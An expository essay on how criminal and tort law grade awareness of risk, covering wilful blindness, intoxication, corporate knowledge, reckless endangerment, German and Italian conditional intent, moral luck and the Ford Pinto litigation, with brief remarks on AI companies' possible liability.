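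A person who suspects something may take care not to find out. Courts call this wilful blindness and often treat it as equivalent to knowledge. Yaffe (2012), in *Intoxication, Recklessness, and Negligence*, gives the standard example of a driver who is about to cross a border and says "Don't tell me what you just put in there!" as somebody fills a secret compartment in his car. If the compartment contains drugs, he is guilty of knowingly importing them.

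The leading American definition comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case about deep fryers. SEB had invented a new kind of fryer and patented it in the United States. Sunbeam, an American company, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB model made for a foreign market, which carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell the product, without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. He found no patent that would prevent the sale.

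SEB sued Pentalpha for encouraging other companies to infringe its patent, a claim that requires the defendant to have known of the patent. A lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk as a substitute for that knowledge. The Supreme Court found this standard too weak but held, by eight votes to one, that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind. Wilful blindness requires the defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The judges considered this a higher standard than recklessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes the decision as the first in which the Supreme Court let wilful blindness replace actual knowledge, and notes that it could affect every federal crime that requires knowledge.

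Wilful blindness matters less when recklessness is enough for guilt. A person who believes that a fact is highly probable is already aware of a substantial risk, so the prosecutor need not prove that he avoided confirming it. If the incurious manager at the chemical plant cancels an inspection because he strongly suspects a leak, his suspicion makes him reckless, and the cancellation is evidence of that suspicion. If he never thinks of inspecting, he has taken no deliberate step to avoid the truth and is not wilfully blind.

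### Drunkenness

English and American courts make one large exception to the requirement of awareness, for people who miss a risk because they chose to get drunk. The House of Lords kept this exception in *R v G*, where its reasoning did not extend to such people. The Model Penal Code states the exception expressly in section 2.08(2), but limits it to people who would have been aware of the risk when sober.

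Yaffe illustrates the intoxication rule with three travellers who each take somebody else's suitcase at an airport. The first realises that it is probably not his and takes it anyway, so he is reckless. The second is in a hurry and doesn't check, so he is negligent. The third thinks the suitcase is his because he had several drinks on the plane. He is as unaware of the risk as the second traveller, but the law treats him as reckless. The rule would not apply if a flight attendant had been giving him vodka that he reasonably believed was soda water.

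One justification for the rule is that getting drunk is itself reckless. Lord Diplock relied on an earlier case for this in *Caldwell* (the passage is reproduced in e-lawresources' *MPC v Caldwell*). But a man who orders a third whisky on a plane is usually not aware of any risk that he will steal a suitcase. He knows only that his judgment will get worse, a much vaguer risk than the crime requires. According to Yaffe, most academic writers oppose the rule because it punishes people as reckless when they deserve to be treated as negligent at most.

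Yaffe himself gives the exception a qualified defence. He accepts that calling the drunk traveller reckless is a legal fiction, but thinks it is fair when the traveller's state of mind is as bad as a reckless person's. Whether it is that bad depends partly on how alcohol affects people's judgment, an experimental question that nobody had yet settled. The exception is therefore less secure than its long acceptance might suggest.

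### Proving awareness

Defendants rarely admit that they saw the danger, so jurors must infer it. The more obvious the risk, the easier this is. In a reckless driving case decided on the same day as *Caldwell*, Lord Diplock said that jurors could infer a driver's state of mind from the way he drove, but must consider any explanation he gave. Crosby suspects that when a risk is obvious, jurors disbelieve an adult who claims to have missed it. If so, *R v G* changed the law more for children and people with disabilities than for other adults.

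Industrial dangers are often not obvious, so prosecutors need other evidence:

- **Documents:** In 2009 investigators traced a deadly salmonella outbreak to the Peanut Corporation of America. Its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, had responded to a delay over test results by writing "just ship it" in an email. A jury convicted him of fraud and food safety crimes in 2014.
- **Warnings:** A warning proves awareness only if it reached the defendant and he understood it. An engineer's memo that nobody opened shows what the engineer knew.
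- **Training and experience:** Nathan Hall's background as a ski racer helped to show that he understood the danger of skiing out of control.
- **Conduct:** A manager who moves his own office away from a leaking tank has probably read the report on it. Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer suggested that it expected him to find a patent.

A public statement can also be evidence of what its author knew, so prosecutors might take an interest in what AI companies have said about the risks of their products.

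A report that records a danger, compares ways of reducing it and explains why the remaining risk is worth taking shows awareness, but it may help the defence by persuading jurors that the decision was reasonable. Jurors also need to be careful about hindsight. A large company receives many warnings, most of them mistaken, and after an accident the one that proved right looks much clearer than it did when it arrived.

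### When a death is certain but the victim is not

Suppose a firm sells a million heaters, and its own reliable tests show that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing somebody. The expected number of deaths is ten, the same as for the chemical plant with 100,000 neighbours. If the risks are independent, the firm can be 99.995% sure that its heaters will kill someone.

| Heaters sold | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
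|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge does not require a person to know who the victim will be. A man who puts a bomb on an airliner to collect insurance on its cargo knowingly kills the passengers, even if he has never seen the passenger list. Read literally, the definition also covers a firm that knows its conduct will kill someone but not whom, and under the Code a knowing killing is murder.

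Prosecutors rarely charge companies with reckless homicide. Indiana charged Ford after three teenagers died in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

Simons defends the lighter treatment in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes individualised knowledge, such as a driver's awareness that he is about to hit the pedestrian in front of him, from statistical knowledge, the awareness that a large activity or a long series of acts will almost certainly hurt someone. A company that builds a skyscraper may know from experience that a worker will probably die during construction. Simons argues that acting with statistical knowledge is often justified and, even when it isn't, is usually much less culpable than acting with individualised knowledge.

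The arithmetic gives some support to this view. If a hundred small firms each sold 10,000 heaters, instead of one firm selling a million, customers would face the same risk and the expected toll would still be ten deaths, but each small firm would have only a 9.5% chance of killing anyone. If statistical certainty counted as knowledge, the large firm would be guilty of murder and the small ones would not, only because of how the market was divided.

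Another, more technical reason for caution is that the definition of knowledge, unlike that of recklessness, does not depend on whether the risk was justified. A company that knows its vaccine will save thousands of lives and kill a few people would therefore fit the definition of a knowing killer, and would have to rely on a separate defence.

The strongest objection concerns firms with no good reason for taking a risk. Suppose a firm could make its heaters safe by adding a $1 part to each, which would cost $1 million in total and save ten lives, but decides not to. It's hard to see why its directors deserve much less blame than a getaway driver who runs over one pedestrian to escape. Simons's claim is about ordinary cases, so it's consistent with this one being worse. Either way, prosecutors could charge recklessness, because the firm was aware of the risk and had a poor reason for taking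 it.

A court that required a fixed minimum level of risk could convict the firm only by adding the customers' risks together. Adding them is easier to accept in the definition of recklessness than in the definition of knowledge, because a firm with a good reason for selling the heaters would not be reckless no matter how many it sold.

Tort law has drawn a similar line. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, recommends limiting this kind of intention to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in a localised area. The neighbours of a chemical plant might be such a group, but heater buyers across a whole country would not.

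### What a company knows

A company has no mind, so courts need a rule for deciding whose awareness counts. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that under the American doctrine of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a corporation is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. If one foreman knows that a valve is dangerous and keeps it in use to meet a production target, the company is reckless too. Slabe, who wants a new offence for AI companies, criticises the rule because a company is just as guilty however good its precautions were.

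Sometimes no single employee knows all the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above that amount, but the bank did not report these. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, approved the instruction because it did not want large companies to use the division of work among employees as an excuse for ignorance.

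It's less clear that recklessness can be proved by combining what different employees know. Suppose one technician at the chemical plant knows that a pipe leaks, while a chemist in another building knows that the gas is lethal. Together they have the information needed to recognise the danger, but neither has consciously disregarded it. Even in the bank's case, the court looked for separate evidence of wilfulness, such as flagrant indifference to the reporting rules, rather than adding employees' knowledge together. Another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected pooled knowledge as proof of guilty knowledge in a 2010 fraud case.

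English courts traditionally held that a company had a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to be its "directing mind and will" had one. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop manager was too junior, so his mistake over a special offer was not the company's. This rule protected large companies most, because their directors are furthest from the work. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against its operator collapsed because the judge refused to combine the failings of several managers, and there was not enough evidence against any one of them.

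Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is guilty if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior management's role must be a substantial element in that breach. The prosecution need not prove that anyone knew of the danger, so the test is closer to gross negligence than to recklessness. Jurors must consider any breach of health and safety law, and may consider whether the company's attitudes or accepted practices encouraged it. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and no individual can be guilty of the offence. The first company convicted, in 2011, had only eight employees, which suggests that the senior management requirement is still easier to meet in a small firm.

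For crimes that do require a guilty mind, Parliament has since made companies liable for the crimes of less senior people. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, if a senior manager commits an economic crime such as fraud while acting within his authority, the company is guilty as well. A government bill of 2025 proposed extending this rule to all crimes, and Slabe describes the English position as recently widened. Prosecutors must still prove that one senior person had the guilty mind. They don't have to prove this for the offence of failing to prevent fraud, which the 2023 Act also created. A large organisation is guilty of that offence if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures.

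Officers are normally guilty only if they were personally at fault, but two Supreme Court decisions on food and drugs set a stricter rule. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs, without requiring proof that he knew about the shipments. The defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975) ran a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in one of its warehouses, and he said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The court held that officers are responsible for violations they had the power to prevent or correct, and that being powerless to do so is a defence.

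The Supreme Court accepted liability without awareness for a minor offence, for which Park was fined $250, in an industry where the public cannot protect itself. Liability under that rule does not mean that an officer was reckless. But Park had received a letter from the Food and Drug Administration about the warehouse before a second inspection found that the rodents were still there. If a company's president ignored a similar letter about a lethal gas leak, prosecutors could use the letter to show that he was personally aware of the danger.

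## What crime is a reckless act if nobody is hurt, and if somebody dies?

Someone who knows of a danger and ignores it is reckless, but which crime he has committed depends mostly on what happens next. Suppose a driver is losing a street race at night and comes to a red light. Buildings hide the side street, so he can't tell whether anyone is about to cross. He thinks he has a 1-in-10 chance of killing somebody, and he accelerates. Under the Model Penal Code, his maximum sentence could be one year, ten years or life.

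### Reckless endangerment

If the junction turns out to be empty, the driver's crime is reckless endangerment. Section 211.2 of the Code covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Pennsylvania General Assembly copied this wording in *Recklessly endangering another person*. The prosecutor must prove recklessness, but not injury.

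Before the Code, most legislatures punished each kind of dangerous behaviour separately. According to the official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a general offence removes the need for a separate law on each dangerous instrument or act. Prosecutors often use it against people who misuse guns or cars. In one Hawaii case, evidence from a vendor and a dirt biker was enough to support the conviction of someone who fired a gun in a populated area.

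The offence is usually minor. The Code sets a maximum of one year in prison, and the Utah Code's *Reckless endangerment* (2022) also makes it a misdemeanour. The Annotated Code of Maryland's *Reckless endangerment* calls it a misdemeanour too but allows up to five years. England has no general offence of this kind, so prosecutors would charge the driver with dangerous driving, which carries up to two years.

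States differ on whether somebody must actually have been in danger. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* requires conduct that "creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury", and the Utah and Maryland provisions are similar. The Code seems to reach further, because it covers conduct that "may place" somebody in danger. It also presumes danger whenever a person knowingly points a gun at somebody, loaded or not. Pennsylvania left that presumption out, and its courts have held that frightening someone with an unloaded gun is not enough for a conviction.

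A defendant can endanger people he could not have identified. Simons describes a Colorado case, *People v. Deskins* (1996), in which a drunk driver hit a vehicle carrying several children. He had not known they were there, but the court upheld his conviction for reckless child abuse because he had disregarded the risk that any car on the road that night might be carrying children. By the same reasoning, a racing driver endangers whoever might be crossing the road. If the police had closed the whole district and nobody could have been there, it would be hard to say he had endangered anyone.

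An observer who knew exactly where every car was could have predicted that this driver would hit nobody. A court therefore can't judge the danger with hindsight, or it would acquit almost everyone who happened to hurt nobody. It has to consider how likely a death was, given the information available when he accelerated.

Defendants sometimes argue that they tried to reduce the danger. In *People v. Reagan* (1999), New York's highest court held that employers who had consulted city officials about a pressurised water pipe, and had warned their workers to avoid it, were not guilty of reckless endangerment. The court reasoned that, because the employers had taken steps to avert the risk, they had not disregarded it. An AI developer with a safety programme would probably make the same argument if charged with endangerment. But a person can reduce a risk and still knowingly leave a large one.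 The employers' precautions are better treated as evidence that they behaved reasonably than as grounds for excusing anyone who takes some precaution.

### Manslaughter, negligent homicide and murder

If a car is crossing and its driver dies, the offence changes even though the racing driver's conduct is the same. These are the Code's maximum sentences, excluding its optional death penalty.

| Result | The driver's fault | Offence | Maximum sentence |
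|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurt | Recklessness | Reckless endangerment (211.2) | 1 year |
| One death | Criminal negligence | Negligent homicide (210.4) | 5 years |
| One death | Recklessness | Manslaughter (210.3) | 10 years |
| One death | Recklessness with extreme indifference | Murder (210.2) | Life |

The difference between manslaughter and negligent homicide is whether the defendant was aware of the risk. In *People v. Strong* (1975), the defendant claimed that he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him without harm. He put three knives and a hatchet into a man's chest, and the man died. New York's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of negligent homicide, because it could have believed that he saw no risk. But in 1981 a Texas court upheld a verdict of reckless manslaughter in a case where the victim had challenged the defendant to draw a loaded gun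 before she could flip open a knife. As Simons reads the decision, the court didn't care whether the defendant had thought the risk of death was minimal.

H2O uses *People v. Cabrera* to teach the difference between criminal negligence and ordinary carelessness. A 17-year-old driver took a bend far too fast and killed three of his passengers. He had not been drinking or racing. New York's highest court overturned his convictions in 2008 because he had made a serious misjudgment but had done nothing else blameworthy enough to make his driving criminal. That decision would not help the racing driver.

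A jury may convict a reckless person of murder if he acted "under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". Simons's example is a person who shoots into an occupied house without meaning to hit anyone. The Code's drafters did not think they could define extreme indifference further, so they left jurors to decide whether the recklessness "can fairly be assimilated to purpose or knowledge".

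An older Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), shows the kind of behaviour they had in mind. Malone, aged 17, put one cartridge in a five-chamber revolver, held it against a 13-year-old friend's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed the boy. Malone said he had not expected the gun to fire, but the court upheld his murder conviction. It put the chance of a shot at 60%, and Malone had no reason to take that risk.

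The racing driver's 1-in-10 risk is smaller than Malone's but just as pointless, so a jury might convict of either manslaughter or murder. Simons worries about this uncertainty because defendants deserve fair warning of a rule that can add decades to a sentence.

### Gross negligence in England

In England, the driver could be guilty of murder only if they intended to kill or seriously injure someone. But one form of manslaughter in English law does not require awareness of any risk, and its maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

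The leading case is *R v Adomako* (1994). During an eye operation, a tube came loose and cut off the patient's oxygen. The anaesthetist did not discover the fault until the patient's heart had stopped, though an expert witness thought that a competent anaesthetist would have noticed within 15 seconds. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for manslaughter. Lord Mackay explained that the anaesthetist must have owed the patient a duty of care and caused the death by breaching it. The jury then had to decide whether, given the risk of death, the conduct was so bad that it was criminal. Lord Mackay admitted that this test was partly circular, since it makes conduct a crime if the jurors think it is one.

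The Court of Appeal limited gross negligence manslaughter in *R v Rose* (2017). An optometrist gave a seven-year-old boy a routine eye test and failed to examine the backs of his eyes properly. A proper examination would have shown signs of fluid building up around his brain. He died five months later. A jury convicted her, but the appeal judges quashed the conviction. The offence requires a serious and obvious risk of death that a reasonable person would foresee from what the defendant knew at the time, and she knew of nothing to suggest that he was dangerously ill. It made no difference that she would have known if she had examined him properly.

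The judges feared that otherwise any professional who carelessly skipped a routine test could be charged with manslaughter if the test would have revealed a fatal illness. Uncomfortably, their ruling makes an optometrist who does half the examination and ignores what she sees more likely to be convicted than one who never looks. But it doesn't protect everyone who fails to check. The chemical plant manager who skips every inspection knows he is handling toxic gas, and that alone makes the risk obvious.

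### Accepting a death in Germany and Italy

German law has no grade between intention and negligence, so the racing driver's act must count as one or the other. Negligent killing carries at most five years in prison, while murder carries a mandatory life sentence. German courts count one kind of risk-taking as intention, known as dolus eventualis or conditional intent. A person has it if he recognises death as a possible and not entirely remote result and accepts it for the sake of his goal, even if he would rather it did not happen. If he recognises the same possibility but seriously trusts, rather than vaguely hopes, that nobody will die, he is only consciously negligent.

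A Berlin street race tested this distinction in BGH (2020), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court. Just after midnight on 1 February 2016, two drivers, identified as H and N, raced along the Kurfürstendamm, a busy street. N had the more powerful car and was winning. As they came out of a bend, both saw a red light about 250 metres ahead at a junction where buildings hid the side street. H pressed the accelerator to the floor. He entered the junction at 160 to 170 km/h, where the limit was 50, and hit a car crossing on a green light. Its driver died at the scene.

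In earlier racing cases, German courts had convicted drivers of negligent killing and imposed short sentences, some of them suspended (Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf 2021, *Developments in German Criminal Law*). In 2017 the Berlin court convicted both drivers of murder and sentenced them to life. The BGH overturned the verdicts in 2018, mainly because the trial judges had found that the drivers were already entering the junction when they accepted that someone might die. By then they could no longer brake, so their acceptance could not have caused the death. The trial judges had also assumed, without evidence, that the drivers felt as safe as if they were "in a tank or in a castle".

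At the retrial in 2019, the Berlin court placed H's decision earlier, when he came out of the bend and could still have stopped. It convicted both men of murder again, and this time the BGH upheld H's conviction. He had told a traffic psychologist that he avoided running the red light at that junction by day but took the risk at night, which helped prove he knew the danger. His faith in his own driving did not help him, because he knew he would see a crossing car too late to avoid it. The most difficult point was the danger to H himself, because a person who expects to die in a crash probably trusts that there won't be one. But H expected the front of his car to hit the side of another, and thought he would suffer only light injuries.

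H's lawyers argued that he could not have accepted a crash, because a crash would have lost him the race. The BGH answered that H had raised the risk as far as he could for a chance of winning, and that the trial court could conclude he was indifferent to everything else. The Federal Constitutional Court then rejected H's complaint in BVerfG (2022). The court accepted that the line between conditional intent and conscious negligence is unclear in borderline cases, but found this tolerable because settled case law explains how to draw it.

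The BGH quashed N's conviction in 2020 because nothing showed that the two men had formed a joint plan to kill in the last few seconds. In 2021 the Berlin court convicted N of attempted murder instead and sentenced him to 13 years, although his car had not hit the victim's. As Davaanyam and colleagues explain, conditional intent is also enough for an attempt in German law. Critics of the first verdict had therefore warned that it would make every equally dangerous race attempted murder even if nobody crashed, which they thought absurd. The new conviction suggests that judges will accept this result, at least when the danger is extreme and somebody has died.

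Even a serious danger to the driver does not rule out conditional intent. In 2019 the BGH upheld a murder conviction in a Hamburg case in which the driver cared more about a chance to escape than surviving. Akte Recht's *Mord im Straßenverkehr* (2019) describes this as the court's first confirmation of a murder verdict for reckless driving. But most fatal speeding leads to much lower sentences. In the BGH's *Verbotenes Kraftfahrzeugrennen mit Todesfolge* (2022), the trial court had sentenced a driver to three and a half years for illegal racing that caused a death, and the BGH sent at least part of the case back for a new trial.

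Italian courts reached the opposite result after a fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers in December 2007. The company was preparing to close the plant and had postponed spending on fire safety there. In 2011 the trial court found that Harald Espenhahn, chief executive of the Italian company, had foreseen a fatal fire and accepted it to save money. It convicted him of voluntary homicide and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years. In 2013 an appeal court reduced the conviction to manslaughter with conscious negligence and the sentence to ten years. It reasoned partly that a fire would cost the company far more than the postponement had saved, so a rational manager would not have accepted one.

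The joint sections of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, agreed in 2014 that he was consciously negligent. They held that a person has dolus eventualis only if he clearly sees the possible death, weighs it against his goal and decides to go ahead even if the death occurs. Judges should infer this from signs such as how far he departed from safe practice, how long he went on, how likely the harm was and how it would affect him. They may also consider whether he would have acted the same way had he been certain of the result. A later court set the sentence at nine years and eight months.

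Espenhahn's successful argument resembles H's unsuccessful one, since each man could say that an accident would defeat his own purpose. The difference may be that everything H risked depended on one moment, with no chance to correct a mistake, while a manager who postpones safety work for months can go on believing that nothing will happen. That belief may be careless and self-serving without amounting to acceptance. Still, it is uncomfortable that the longer and more deliberate decision led to the lesser offence.

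An American court would not need to draw this line to find the defendant reckless. Davaanyam and colleagues point out that recklessness under the Code covers both conditional intent and conscious negligence, because it requires awareness of the risk but no particular attitude to the result. Several German scholars have proposed a similar category for that reason. But American jurors face much the same question when they decide between manslaughter and murder.

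### Beliefs and attitudes

In *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, Simons (2014) argues that the Code's ranking mixes desire with belief. Purpose concerns what the actor wants, while knowledge and recklessness concern how likely he believes the harm to be. How much a person wants a harm, or how little he minds it, can vary separately from how probable he thinks it is, so a ranking that combines the two will sometimes put people in the wrong order.

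Suppose a nurse gives a dying man in agony, at his request, a dose of morphine that she knows will kill him. Another man fires into an occupied house for amusement, thinking that he will probably miss everyone, and kills a child. The nurse kills knowingly and the gunman recklessly, but few people would blame her more. The Code's drafters partly recognised this problem when they made reckless killing murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. A jury can therefore convict both of murder, but it cannot grade his crime as worse than hers.

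A negligent person can be more culpable than a reckless one. Simons compares two babysitters. One leaves a baby on a bed for a minute to help another child, knowing that this is unsafe. The other never thinks about whether the baby is safe because she doesn't care. The first is reckless and the second only negligent. Simons also cites George Fletcher's view that a car manufacturer that never investigates safety is more culpable than one that investigates and then puts cost too far ahead of safety.

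In principle, Simons would replace the single ranking with separate scales for the actor's beliefs, his desires and how faulty his conduct was. He doesn't expect legislatures to adopt them. A more modest change would treat people as reckless if they failed to notice a risk for a seriously culpable reason. Simons admits that jurors might apply this vague test inconsistently. It might also punish bad character instead of bad acts. For example, if a driver carelessly backs over a child and then laughs, the laughter is despicable but has no bearing on how he drove.

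One answer is to count an attitude only if it affected what the person did. The Italian judges try to do this by asking whether the person would have gone ahead if certain of the result. But this test excuses too many people. The cost-cutting manager at the chemical plant would surely have paid for the repair if she had known that a neighbour would die. Even H would probably have braked for a car he could see, since hitting it would have ended the race. Both were at fault because they gave too little weight to a chance of someone's death when the gain was small. Judging that fault depends on the size of the risk as well as the attitude, so Simons's scales can't replace the Code's question about what the actor believed.

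### Luck and punishment

Whichever scale a court uses, it measures the racing driver's fault at the moment he accelerates, but his sentence also depends on whether a car happens to be crossing. Germany made illegal racing an offence in 2017. Davaanyam and colleagues give the penalties as up to two years for taking part, up to five years for a driver who intentionally endangers someone's life, and one to ten years if that danger causes a death. Under the Code, a reckless driver's maximum rises from one year to ten if somebody dies.

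The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in the 1970s. Most people believe that a person deserves blame only for what he controls. But they also blame the driver who kills someone more than the one who gets through the junction safely, and experiments on ordinary people's judgments support this.

Those who would ignore results in setting punishment argue that offenders don't control them. Once a driver has taken a risk, he cannot affect whether another car is there. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, with Stephen Morse, argued in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that a person deserves punishment according to the risks he believes he is imposing and his reasons for imposing them. On this view, two drivers who take the same risk for the same reason would receive the same sentence. A death would matter only as evidence, for instance that the risk was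 larger than the driver admitted.

The Code's drafters partly adopted this view. A person who tries to commit a crime and fails usually faces the same maximum sentence as one who succeeds, except for the most serious offences. But nobody can be guilty of attempted reckless manslaughter, because an attempt to cause a death requires aiming to kill or believing that a death will follow. Luck therefore makes a much bigger difference to a reckless driver's punishment than to that of most people who attempt theft.

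Defenders of counting results reply that the argument from control, applied consistently, would mean nobody deserves blame. The driver also had no control over his temperament or over which rival stopped beside him at the lights, and without those influences he might never have raced. The legal philosopher Michael Moore adds that killing someone is a worse wrong than endangering him, and that people deserve to answer for the wrongs they have actually done.

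The point about temperament has a good reply. Luck in a person's character or circumstances changes what he decides to do, so it at least affects the thing we blame him for, whereas luck at the junction doesn't change his decision. Moore's point is harder to answer, and it may be a mistake to treat what a driver owes and how much he is to blame as one question. The driver who kills has more to apologise for and more to repair, which tort law already recognises by making him pay. It doesn't follow that he is a more blameworthy person or that he deserves nine more years in prison.

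The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1989 that punishing by results might work as a lottery, in which everyone who takes the same risk faces the same chance of the heavier sentence. Under the Code's maximum sentences, a reckless driver faces one year if nobody dies and ten if someone does. A driver who creates a 1-in-10 risk of death faces an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years, and one who creates a 1-in-100 risk faces an average of 1.09 years. The average penalty rises with the danger, and no court has to estimate the probability. Lewis was unsure whether this made the practice just, and a prisoner serving ten years might reasonably ask why chance should decide his sentence.

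There are also practical reasons to keep the difference in sentences. Police investigate deaths far more thoroughly than near misses. Equal sentences would mean either long prison terms for thousands of people who hurt nobody, or very short ones for people who killed someone. These are reasons to be cautious about changing the sentences, but they don't show that the unlucky driver is worse than the lucky one.

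Those who would ignore results and most of those who would count them agree that causing a death is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Suppose a careful driver is going slowly through a green light when a child runs out, and she cannot avoid killing him. If we judged acts by their actual results alone, she would be worse than the man who raced through the red light and hit nobody. Most of those who would count results avoid this conclusion by increasing the blame for a death only when the person was already at fault. Judging both drivers by the harm to be expected when they acted also avoids it, because the racing driver's expected harm is 0.1 deaths whether or not another car comes, and the careful driver's is close to zero.

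## How does tort law treat a company that knew the danger and went ahead?

In a civil suit, the racing driver would owe the family of the person he killed the same compensation as a driver who glanced away for a second and hit the same car. Likewise, a company that sells a dangerous product owes an injured customer the same compensation whether it overlooked the danger or knew about it. But if it knew, a court may also punish it, and it may lose the insurance and contract terms that would otherwise have limited its loss.

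### Grades of fault in tort

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines the grades of blame for cases of physical and emotional harm. Under section 3, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, judged mainly by the three variables in the Hand formula.

Section 2 sets two conditions for recklessness. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone else in his situation. The burden of taking the precaution must also be so small compared with the risk that failing to take it shows indifference.

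The first condition covers more conduct than the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness. A manager who knows that a tank is corroded and that the gas inside is lethal can be reckless in tort even if he never infers the danger from those facts. Under the Code, he would be negligent at most.

The second condition depends on how small the burden of the precaution was compared with the risk. At the chemical plant, a manager who left out the first filter saved $200,000 and accepted $900,000 of expected harm. That is negligent, but a burden of more than a fifth of the risk is hardly slight. The heater firm refused to spend $1 million to save ten lives. If a life is worth $10 million, it accepted $100 million of expected harm to avoid a burden 1% as large, which looks like indifference.

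Intention, in section 1, covers harm that a person aims at and harm that he knows is substantially certain to follow.

Gross negligence has no section of its own, but a comment to section 2 explains that the term, taken literally, means especially bad negligence, which is less than recklessness. States define it differently. In California it is an extreme departure from reasonable care, whatever the defendant was thinking. In New York it is conduct that comes close to intentional wrongdoing, and a Texas statute requires actual awareness of an extreme risk. The incurious manager who never inspected his plant could therefore be grossly negligent in California but not in Texas.

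### What a higher grade costs the defendant

American courts can order a defendant to pay punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation that is meant to punish him and deter others. Ordinary negligence generally does not justify them. California's statute requires "oppression, fraud, or malice", and plaintiffs there must now prove it by clear and convincing evidence, according to Advocate's *Punitive damages*, an article for trial lawyers. That is a higher standard than the usual civil one.

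Insurance covers less as fault increases. A company can insure itself against its own negligence, but not against harm it causes on purpose. Several states, including California and New York, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, because the punishment would otherwise fall on the insurer. A reckless company's insurer may therefore pay the compensatory damages while the company pays the punitive damages itself.

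Contracts also protect a defendant less when its negligence is gross. In 2007 California's highest court considered a release that a mother had signed before her disabled 14-year-old daughter drowned at a city's summer camp. The court held that the release could excuse ordinary negligence but not gross negligence. New York's highest court ruled similarly in 1992 on a clause that limited a fire alarm company's liability. The company's dispatcher had ignored signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper, and the clause would not protect the company if a jury found this grossly negligent. Gross negligence also removes some statutory caps on damages. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limits the damages that the operator of an offshore well must pay ($75 million in 2010), but the limit does not apply if gross negligence caused the spill.

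A higher grade of blame can also defeat the argument that the victim was partly at fault. Suppose a careless pedestrian suffers a $1 million loss and is 20% responsible for it. In Virginia and North Carolina, any carelessness by the victim still bars a negligence claim, so he recovers nothing from a negligent driver. If the driver's conduct was wilful or wanton, the pedestrian recovers the full $1 million. Most states now let juries divide the loss, so he would usually recover about $800,000 from a negligent driver. The grade matters less in those states, although jurors are likely to assign a reckless driver a larger share of the loss.

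### Grimshaw v. Ford

A California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages over the Pinto two years before an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide over the same model. The California Court of Appeal described the evidence in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), where the judges had to read it in the way most favourable to the side that won at trial.

On 28 May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway, with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw as her passenger. A faulty carburettor stalled the engine, and the car coasted to a halt in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The impact pushed the Pinto's fuel tank forward on to a metal flange or bolts, which punctured it. Petrol sprayed into the passenger compartment and caught fire. Mrs Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with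 severe burns over his entire body and faced years of surgery.

Ford had wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000, and it had hurried the design. The styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a collision. In Ford's own crash tests at about 21 miles per hour, tanks punctured and leaked. A modified car with a rubber bladder in the tank passed at 21 miles per hour, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31.

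According to the evidence, a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would have cost only $15.30 per car in total. These changes would have kept the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie struck from behind at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

Harley Copp, the former Ford executive in charge of crash testing, testified that senior managers knew about the test results and the cheap remedies but went ahead to save money. Ford replied that it had dismissed him for absences and poor work. Copp said he was dismissed for speaking out about safety.

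The jury also saw a report that Ford managers had discussed in April 1971. It recommended waiting until 1976 to put bladders or padded "flak suits", at $4 to $8 a car, on all the models that needed them. The court put the saving from this delay at $20.9 million, although the passage it quoted from the report gives $10.9 million. That passage compares the cost of parts and contains no estimate of deaths. The jury had to rely mainly on Copp for the claim that Ford had balanced lives against profits.

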